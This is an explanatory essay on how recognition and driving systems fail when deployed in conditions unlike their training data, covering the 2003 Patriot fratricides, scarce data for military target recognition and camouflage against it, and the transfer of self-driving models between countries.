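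The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the RAF board of inquiry's findings on how Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles. The software used an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, "based on the known threat from Iraq".

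Covering missiles from around the world made the Patriot system worse. Each additional type of missile widens the range of speeds and descents that the software treats as hostile, so more friendly aircraft fall inside it. If the enemy doesn't have that missile, the extra coverage has no benefit. The worldwide list was more complete than a list of Iraqi missiles, but it didn't represent Iraq.

Tighter criteria might have let a missile reach the battery if Iraq had obtained one that Western intelligence didn't know about. The board's summary doesn't estimate that risk. Engineers also can't tell from a list of missiles, however accurate, how many friendly aircraft will match it. They would need flight profiles of the aircraft using the same airspace. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, so other aircraft had probably flown similar profiles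 before it.

Those aircraft would have been safe if their IFF worked. The board found that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and most had nothing to do with the classification criteria:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working.
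- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats instead of the specific ones in Iraq. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
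- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.
- The planners who set the return route had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Either way, they had little time to question the symbol on the screen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of how crews came to trust the system so much.

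### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence over the whole 2003 campaign a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

It also identified three shortfalls behind the attacks on friendly forces. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software seemed to be "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. Its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the nine missiles were spread over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew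 about 41,000 sorties.

A covariate shift, here a change in the mix of targets, can greatly change the share of engagements that are mistakes. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic behind some of Patriot's automatic operation was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to fight incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers near-autonomous firing reasonable there but not in Patriot's lower and more crowded airspace. EASA addresses the same problem for learned models in its objective on reuse, which covers whether the old and new ODDs are compatible.

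The second loss, a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, had a different cause, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented it. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By then, commanders were keeping launchers on standby to allow a second check before firing. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

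### What representative tests would have exposed

Whether a test would have found these faults depends on which conditions it varied.

| Fault | Test that would miss it | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock error | Many runs of a few hours each | One run of over 20 hours, ending with a simulated Scud |
| Broad missile criteria | Friendly flights with working IFF | The same flights with IFF switched off |
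| Hidden IFF failure | A check before take-off | Queries in flight and deliberate power failures |
| Missing codes and communications | An exercise with a fully equipped battery | An exercise with the battery as it was in Kuwait |

More test data alone would not have revealed the clock error. A thousand four-hour tests, 4,000 hours in total, would have passed without the system losing a Scud, even if the simulated missiles had matched Iraq's perfectly in speed and direction. Testers would have had to include running time among the conditions to represent, but Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for it to matter.

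Testing the missile criteria required complete data more than representative data. A representative sample could easily omit a flight whose IFF was not working and that was descending towards a battery, just as a random sample of landings can omit foggy nights. Testers would have had to create the combination deliberately.

Data about aircraft and missiles would not have revealed that one battery lacked its codes and part of its equipment, because those facts were specific to that unit in that week. Test data also could not have prevented the corrected software from arriving late at Dhahran, since the Army had already found and fixed the fault.

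The analogy with machine learning is weakest for repairs. GAO's investigators could trace the clock error to particular machine instructions, and the Army released a correction five days after receiving the Israeli data. A neural network trained to recognise targets has no single faulty line to correct. Its developers would probably have to collect new examples, retrain it and test it again, including on targets the old version handled well.

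Tests had already produced errors similar to the 2003 failures, so those failures also differ from a case of missing data. A 1996 Pentagon report quoted in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests from the early 1990s. In one later exercise, Patriot would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation if its missiles had been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and again engaged friendly forces in simulation in April 2002.

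At the war's rate of one loss per 20,000 sorties, an exercise with 1,000 sorties would have had only about a 5% chance of showing even one loss. The exercises did expose the weakness, so they must have been harder on the system than the war was, or lacked protections that the war had. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the misclassification seen in tests and that crew training never covered it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

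After the war, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, asked for more representative tests. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its entry on Patriot for the 2005 fiscal year, called for simulations with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", and for tests during large exercises with other forces. A flight test in December 2007 was meant to check improvements to the classification software, but according to the 2008 entry both targets failed, so the test produced no result. In its 2017 report, DOT&E still listed the tests in large exercises as outstanding, along with a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote the same year that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events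 did not follow the script.

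## Target recognition with unfamiliar sensors, terrain and camouflage

The Patriot software that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile followed criteria that people had written. Newer systems can recognise targets with models trained on labelled images, so their criteria depend on which images the developers could get. Military developers often lack images of foreign equipment in foreign terrain, and an opponent can change how that equipment looks once the system is in use.

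### How a recogniser learns and why images are scarce

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition from radar images, divides the task into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which labels each one. Camera systems use the same two steps. Developers train them much as they train a runway finder, and the algorithm learns which colours, textures and shapes go with each label.

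Some weapons depend more on the model's output than others. Ukraine has used the US-made Hornet attack drone since spring 2026. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it (RFE/RL, 2026). A long-range missile that has to find a parked aircraft by itself has no operator to correct a mistake.

According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, nobody can collect more images of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles on demand, as a car company can collect more pictures of pedestrians by sending out more cars. A military may have plenty of overhead images of a weapon but very few from any other angle.

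Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes that useful images are scattered across organisations and classification levels, and that the rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Pierson adds that targeting needs finer labels than ordinary analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Those labels must be updated for new variants and camouflage.

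Recording targets takes a lot of work even when they are cooperative. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) is a set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, for which vehicles and sites could be hired. Eight people still needed six months to collect the data, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking it. In *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis based on six publications, Vasankari (2026) concludes that data are the main constraint on military AI.

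### The US Air Force test

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile that the sensor viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that in this second task it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

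The 90% in the headline is the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not an earlier score. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". In 100 identifications, a user who trusted that estimate would expect about ten mistakes and get about 75. Daedalean's landing network was similarly overconfident on unseen runways.

Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two data sets, and the account doesn't separate their effects. The Defense One article doesn't give the accuracy under the original conditions, the number of images or a definition of accuracy, and it doesn't mention a change of country. The Air Force could have got the same result with both sensors at one test range, so the test is evidence about sensors and viewing angles rather than about moving a system to another country.

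### Radar images from different sites

Published experiments with radar images are more informative because they usually change one condition at a time. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground and works at night and in any weather. The standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99% on it.

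*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) trained a network on MSTAR images after blanking out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since about 2004 that the background in these images can reveal the vehicle. The details of the original data collection that might explain why are not public.

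ATRNet-STAR includes a test for a change of scene. Developers train a network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then test it on the same types of vehicle in a city, a factory and woodland. Ten networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the new scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. The best of them reached 96.4% when training and test images came from the same mix of scenes. Shaya repeated the experiment with parts of each image removed.

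| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The background was a good clue to the vehicle's type in the training scenes but nearly useless elsewhere. Removing it raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so it had been misleading the network there. But most of the drop in accuracy remained, perhaps partly because about two-thirds of the visible area in the "vehicle" images was still ground. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide. The surroundings also change the radar image of the vehicle itself, because buildings can put it in shadow and trees can add echoes.

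The 96.8% figure probably overstates performance, because Shaya measured it on images that were withheld from training but came from the same scenes, and images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical.

Pretraining on general radar data did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored 16.8% in new scenes. In familiar conditions, it matched the ordinary network on whole images but scored four to six points higher than that network when the vehicle was removed, which suggests that it relied more on the background. A buyer could not have seen this from the usual accuracy figure alone.

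Shaya then tested the effect of the radar's depression angle, which is how steeply it looks down. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, however many angles the images covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. A network trained only at 15 degrees scored 88% on held-back images at that angle and 22.4% on images at 60 degrees. A change of angle can therefore cause a drop as large as the one Simpson described, even with the same radar and vehicles, though this doesn't prove that the angle caused the Air Force result.

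Training on images from more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one trained at 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 66.6% because fewer of its images came from the most useful angle. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better by finding out how the customer will use the system than by collecting images for every possible use. Shaya did not test whether the result holds with much more data.

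Gaps in training data are more dangerous when they affect only some vehicle types than when they affect all of them. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees and of 30 types at 60 degrees as well, then tested them at 60 degrees. Accuracy on the ten types missing at that angle was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. Each type had 230 training images in both cases, so the drop came from moving some of the other types' images to 60 degrees. The networks labelled almost 90% of the images of the ten missing types as one of the other 30. They were right 69% of the time on those 30 types, so a user could easily think they worked at 60 degrees.

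Armies are likely to have gaps like this, since they can photograph their own vehicles from every side and an opponent's from only a few. Shaya suggests that the system compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the training images of each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the difference is large. This check would not catch unfamiliar terrain or paint.

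### Camera images from simulators and military sites

Developers who lack photographs of foreign equipment can use simulated images instead. For *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025) built six virtual environments, including forests, a city park and a Mediterranean island, and placed tanks, helicopters, drones, other vehicles, artillery and soldiers in them. They trained detectors on about 6,000 images from these environments and tested them on 174 real photographs from the web. The scores below are average precision out of 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

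| Training data | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 15.3 |
| Simulated images and unlabelled real ones | 10.6–13.8 |
| Simulated images, and real ones labelled with the type of object but not its position | 73.3 |
| Simulated images, then 600 fully labelled real ones | 80.1 |
| 600 fully labelled real images only | 80.4 |

The last two rows used the same kind of detector. Adding the 6,000 simulated images did not improve the score on this measure, but raised it from 46.2 to 51.5 on a stricter one. Unlabelled photographs did not help, although the networks in that row also started from a weaker base than the others. Labels helped even when they gave only the type of object, which takes an annotator much less time than drawing boxes.

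Real training images might help a military customer less than they did in this experiment. The 600 training photographs came from the same web collections as the test photographs, so the two sets may have looked more alike than images from two battlefields would. The test set also contained only 40 tanks. Because the locations of the web photographs were not recorded, the experiment measures the effect of moving from simulated to real images, but not of moving between countries.

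Weather has a similar effect. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, simulated a drone looking straight down on a city and trained six detectors, one only on clear conditions and each of the others mostly on one of rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The detectors scored 0.67 to 0.73 in weather that matched their training and 0.15 to 0.57 on three test sets with mixed weather.

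The detector trained in clear conditions did worst in all three mixed sets. Among the other five, the main effect used in training made little difference. In the first mixed set, the detectors trained mainly on snow, dust, leaves and rain all scored 0.57, and the one trained mainly on fog scored 0.55. Each was also trained on small amounts of the other effects, which may explain the similar scores. Some variety in training therefore gave partial protection against combinations that the developers had not included, but these five detectors scored only 0.31 or 0.32 in the hardest set.

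Ngu and colleagues also tried learned rules that discard implausible detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. In the hardest set, the rules raised the share of detections that were correct from 16% to 54% for the detector trained in clear conditions. But the rules could not recover missed objects, and this detector found only 13% of the objects in the images.

A European defence project called STORE has recorded military vehicles at one site in France and another in Norway. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from these recordings. The detectors had been trained on civilian images. Their task was easy by military standards, because they had to find people and vehicles but not identify the type of vehicle.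 Even so, the best detector only approached an average precision of 30%. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results for aerial views but worsened them for ground views.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores make that plausible, but the team did not train a detector on such images for comparison, so the study can't show how much they would have helped. It also can't separate the effect of country from the effect of viewpoint, because all the French recordings came from the air and all the Norwegian ones from the ground.

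### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of Russian army trucks painted with white zebra stripes. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, says the bloggers described the paint as a way to confuse drones that use AI. Ukraine had been attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use.

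Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russian crews could then change the pattern. Photographs soon showed a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes.

Others doubt that the paint works. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said it would not prevent strikes "in any way" (UNITED24 Media, *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026). A pro-war Russian channel quoted by Charter 97 (2026) also said the paint was unlikely to affect current algorithms. None of these accounts compares how often drones hit painted and unpainted trucks.

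Humphreys and Kolesnyk could both be right, because the paint might cause software to miss a truck that a person can see easily. According to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published by Humphreys's own Radionavigation Laboratory, remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, says a human always authorises a strike. The paint's value to Russia would then depend on how often operators rely on the software to point out vehicles, and on which sensors the drones carry. An expert quoted by RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, points out that drones may combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which respond to heat.

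An earlier Russian measure has somewhat better support. In 2023, photographs showed Russian military aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft covered this way, but she gave no figures.

There is little public evidence of how well foreign-made recognisers perform in Ukraine. RFE/RL describes how an operator uses the Hornet drone but gives no rate of correct identifications. A successful strike wouldn't establish that rate either. If an operator chose the target, the strike shows that the drone could reach it, but doesn't show whether the software could have told a military truck from a civilian one.

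### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An opponent can change how it paints its trucks in response to the model, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a model handles it badly. The error rate in use is still Σ Q(x) · e(x), where Q(x) is the frequency of input x and e(x) is the chance of error on it. But an opponent can find inputs with a high e(x) and produce more of them, so Q(x) depends on the model.

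Suppose a recogniser misses 5% of green trucks and 60% of striped ones, and one truck in 1,000 is striped when the developer collects test data. The measured miss rate is about 5.1%, which is correct at the time. If the opponent then paints stripes on every truck, the miss rate rises to 60%. The developer could not have predicted this rise by reweighting the test results, because the correct weights depend on a decision the opponent had not yet made.

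A past average therefore doesn't reliably predict future errors. The relevant figure is closer to the error rate on the most effective disguise the opponent can find and afford. Measuring that rate would require data on every possible disguise rather than a representative sample, and nobody can list them all.

A recogniser trained to ignore paint and respond only to a truck's shape could mistake civilian trucks for military ones, because their shapes are similar. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a system trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. Broader criteria would match more disguised vehicles but also more civilian ones, just as Patriot's broad missile criteria matched a friendly aircraft.

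An opponent can also corrupt the data that developers collect. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research report warning that hostile forces may feed misleading data to military systems. It also argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the sample used to build and verify a system.

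The opponent also has limited data. Russian commanders can't observe the recogniser's e(x), only which trucks get hit, and those losses also depend on the operators, the weather and the route. They may therefore repaint hundreds of trucks in a pattern that makes no difference. This gives the developer some time but no guarantee.

### Whether retraining can keep pace

Supporters of fast retraining can reply that data don't need to represent every future disguise if developers can collect new images and update the model quickly. Ukraine is trying to make this possible for foreign developers as well. In March 2026, its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform that lets allies train models on Ukrainian battlefield data without receiving sensitive material. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the data include millions of annotated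 images from tens of thousands of combat flights and that Ukraine updates them constantly. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, the scheme covers models for semi-autonomous weapons.

For use in Ukraine, this is far better than guessing from another country's images. The experiments by Jeong and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labelled images from the right source can be more useful than thousands of simulated ones. Labels that are quick to make may also be enough to make progress. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapted car detectors to new regions using images labelled only with whether a car was present. It used aerial photographs from places including New Zealand and Utah, and generated synthetic images in the style of the new region. Scores rose by 4–23% compared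 with training only on the old region, but the method still needed images from the new region.

Whether this is fast enough depends on the delay. Suppose again that the recogniser misses 5% of trucks in familiar paint and 60% in unfamiliar paint, and that the opponent repaints every truck every T days. If developers need L days to collect images, label them, retrain the model, test it and install it, and L is no longer than T, the average miss rate is

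5% + 55% · L / T

If the pattern changes every 30 days, the model misses an average of 10.5% of targets with a three-day retraining delay and about 23% with a ten-day delay. With a 30-day delay, it is always one pattern behind and misses 60%. Retraining can therefore keep the average low, but the model still performs badly on each new pattern until it is retrained.

The 60% could fall over time, because a recogniser that has learned from many camouflage patterns may cope better with the next one. Similarly, the detectors trained in bad weather coped better with mixed weather than the one trained in clear conditions. But their training had included a little of every effect in the test, and an adversary, unlike the weather, can choose patterns to defeat the recogniser.

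The delay is also hard to shorten. Few vehicles have the new paint just after a change, so new images are scarce, and many frames from one flight count as little more than one sample. Annotators can also mark only the vehicles that someone has noticed, so the best-hidden ones are likely to be missing from the training set or to appear in it as empty ground.

Pierson describes other delays, which come from approval processes that "freeze models in time" and from the need to validate targeting models across sensors, conditions and time. A military that skipped some of this testing would be using a model whose error rate on civilian vehicles nobody had measured since the last change. Each new version also raises the question of whether earlier test results and legal weapons reviews still apply.

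A developer that trains a recogniser on data from Ukraine and sells it elsewhere is also relying on foreign data. The data show Russian equipment on Ukrainian ground, filmed by the cameras on Ukrainian drones. Brave1 says it is "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage but gives no details. A customer on another continent would need its own supply of recent images, and before a war starts it may have none showing how an opponent will disguise its vehicles.

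## Driving systems taken from one country to another

The effect of moving a model between countries is easier to measure for cars than for weapons, because companies and universities have published labelled recordings of traffic from several countries. Researchers can train a model on one country's recordings and count its mistakes on another's. Regulators have also had to decide whether to accept driving systems approved in another country, most recently Tesla's.

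### German detectors on American roads

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared five data sets. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day and in clear weather. Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), Lyft (Palo Alto) and Waymo (Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco) were recorded in the United States, and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. All five include data from lidar, a laser scanner that records surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. A detector uses these points to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was more than 70% of the total volume the two covered together.

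For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5 out of 100 on KITTI but 11.9 on Waymo. A detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 on Waymo.

The detectors were mostly finding the cars but getting their size wrong. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap requirement, detectors trained on the other data sets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on KITTI itself. Germany's best-selling car was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long, and America's best-selling vehicle was a Ford pickup about five metres long. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

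Suppose an American car is 5.0 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.8 high, and the detector draws a box of 4.2 by 1.65 by 1.5 metres entirely inside it. The overlap is 73% seen from above, which passes, but 61% in three dimensions, which fails. A box that is too small is an error that matters when a car is calculating how much room it has to get past, but it is less dangerous than missing the other vehicle.

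The team corrected for size by enlarging the cars in the German training scenes, along with their laser points, by the difference between the two countries' average car sizes. It then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This method needs only the average car size from the new country, which a vehicle registration office could supply, and no recordings. The team also tried training the German detector further on ten labelled local scenes.

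| Tested on | KITTI detector, unchanged | After size correction | After ten local scenes | Detector trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

The size correction recovered between 43% and 68% of the loss. A cruder version, which added the size difference to the finished boxes without retraining, reached only 16.2 on Waymo and lowered the Argoverse score to 9.0. The detector had already partly adjusted to the larger cars, so adding the difference could make the boxes too large.

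The rest of the loss may not be due to the change of country. A detector trained on Argoverse scored 40.2 on Waymo, 45 points below one trained on Waymo itself, although both data sets are American. Argoverse and Waymo use different laser scanners, as do KITTI and Waymo.

### New streets and new countries

More recent experiments test planners, which work out the path that the car should follow. Their scores can be misleadingly high when they are tested in the place where they were trained. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for planners, lie within four metres of a training scene. A planner can then rely on a memorised street layout instead of working it out from the images. In one Las Vegas scene, a planner predicted a road that was outside the cameras' view.

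The team re-divided the recordings so that training and test streets hardly overlapped, then compared planners trained on the old and new divisions on the same scenes. With the new division, three planners that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale, and a simple planner without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. The planner with the largest drop scored zero on 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. When the team removed Pittsburgh from the original training set, two planners' scores fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in the other cities.

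Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss in performance. They used a different planner from Poh and colleagues, and a benchmark that partly redraws scenes from positions off the recorded route, where remembering the street may help less. Poh and colleagues do not settle whether their result would hold on such scenes.

A developer who compares a system's score on familiar streets at home with its score abroad may attribute to the change of country a loss that any new street would have caused. This problem affects the most common test of transfer between countries, from Boston to Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a planner trained only on Boston had an average error of 0.61 metres there, measured against the human driver's path, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three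 districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, where the highest district rate was five times the lowest. In the standard split of the nuScenes dataset, test locations overlap heavily with training locations, so if the researchers used it, the Boston figures are probably too good.

Adapting the planner without labels while it drove recovered 10–36% of the lost accuracy. Training on local recordings seems to help more. *RoCA* (2025) tested transfer between two cities, in both directions, on scenes where the car had to turn. Further training on data from the destination city reduced one planner's error by 26% in one direction and 34% in the other. The paper's own method did nearly as well without records of the paths that local drivers had taken.

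Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested how much this difference contributed to the drop in performance by mirroring the map, so that the planner received left-hand traffic as right-hand traffic. This improved performance only slightly. The paper attributes the remaining loss to differences in road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density. These are mainly covariate shifts, like the difference in car sizes, and data from more varied places could reduce them.

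Differences in traffic behaviour are harder to classify. If drivers in the new country only leave smaller gaps, that is another covariate shift. But if flashing the headlights means "go ahead" in one country and "I'm coming through" in the other, that is a concept shift, because the correct prediction for the same scene has changed.

### Rules that change at the border

Traffic rules can also cause a concept shift. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning right at a red light, which is often allowed in the United States and China but generally prohibited in Japan, Singapore and the UK. The comparison is imperfect because traffic in the last three countries keeps left, so a right turn there crosses the oncoming lane. New York City is a better example because it bans most right turns on red, which much of the United States allows, but has the same lights and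 drives on the same side of the road.

A model can't learn that New York City forbids right turns on red from recordings made in places that allow them. More of these recordings would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Adding the car's location to the inputs helps in principle, because the same image can then have different right answers in different cities. But the model still has no examples from the new city, so someone has to supply either local examples or the rule itself.

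Ma and colleagues tested how vision-language models, which answer questions about images, perform when given the relevant local driving rule. They wrote 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in six countries and did not tell the models which country each scene showed. On questions about what a scene contained, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 97.0% right for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. When the team added the relevant Japanese rule to the question, its score for Japan rose to 82.4%. The models often noticed Japan's stop sign, an inverted triangle, but didn't connect it with the rule for stopping.

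The experiment makes supplying rules look easier than it would be on the road. The team selected the relevant rule for each question, and models did noticeably worse when given a wrong one. The rule text also revealed some answers. Another model, InternVL3-8B, scored 77.2% overall with the rule and the image, and 65.5% with the rule but no image. The test was harder than driving in one respect, because a real car can use satellite navigation to identify the country. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do.

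Ma and colleagues also trained models to apply the rules when the question didn't include them. Qwen's score for Japan rose to 97.2%. The training covered the same six countries as the test, so it provides no evidence about other countries.

### Whether broad training can replace local data

Some developers argue that a large model trained in enough different places needs little or no data from a new country. In the strongest version of this argument, a model trained on varied roads has learned to follow whatever lanes, signs and traffic it finds, so developers only need to add the local rules and perhaps a few examples.

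The best published evidence for this comes from simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) trained simulated cars with rewards for progress along the road, without recordings of human drivers. A version trained only on maps of American cities had never driven on the left, but it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The simulated cars seem to have learned to follow the lanes instead of keeping to one side. This may explain why mirroring the map helped the Boston planner so little, since that planner had learned by imitating human drivers in Boston.

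But the simulator placed these cars on an accurate map of Singapore. A real car must also recognise lanes, signs and other vehicles from its sensors, the task at which the KITTI detector failed. *TerraZero* is therefore good evidence that driving skill can transfer once the car knows the road layout, but it provides little evidence about whether perception transfers.

Variety in training data can also matter more than volume. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) trained models to predict how traffic scenes develop. A model trained on a mixture of two data sets had 16.5% less prediction error (which the paper calls "surprise") than a model trained on the same number of scenarios, 63,000, from one data set. However, the test scenes came from the data set that only the mixture included, so the result supports collecting data from the place of use at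 least as much as it supports variety. A model trained on three times as much data, all from the same data set as the test scenes, did not match the mixture, but its training was unstable and the researchers ran it only once.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested whether a developer can reuse what a planner learned elsewhere. They tried a planner with separate expert modules for four sites, including Nagoya University's campus, on three unfamiliar sites in the same Japanese prefecture as Nagoya. Even choosing the best expert for every scene, with hindsight, reduced the average sideways offset by only 0.9 metres. Further training that included 20 scenes from one of the new sites reduced the offset from 12.4 to 6.9 metres across all three.

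This suggests that a little local data can help a lot, including at nearby sites that supplied none. But the offset is the car's largest sideways distance from the line of its starting lane, so a car that correctly follows a bend also has a high offset. Two other methods had low offsets because they planned paths that barely moved the car or ignored its surroundings. In a separate test, training on three cities reduced the offset in a fourth but made the driving worse in a simulation where the car's decisions affected what happened next. Li and colleagues say they have not yet shown an improvement in actual driving.

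Developers claim more than the published results support. Varied training reduces the amount of local data a system needs, and ten or twenty local scenes can recover much of the performance lost in a new country. But none of the experiments shows that a system using real sensors can do without local data, and ten scenes are far too few to measure how often it makes a rare, dangerous mistake.

### Local data in company deployments

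Companies have made larger claims, usually without publishing comparable measurements. Wayve, a London company that trains a single model to drive from sensor data, said in 2025 that it had adapted its British system to American roads with about 500 hours of local driving data. A regulator cannot tell from that figure how often a safety driver had to intervene afterwards.

Waymo, which has long operated driverless taxis in the United States, evidently did not expect its American data to be enough for its first foreign cities. In December 2024 it announced that drivers from a Japanese taxi company would first drive its cars manually in Tokyo to map the streets. Its London programme, announced in October 2025, also began with people behind the wheel.

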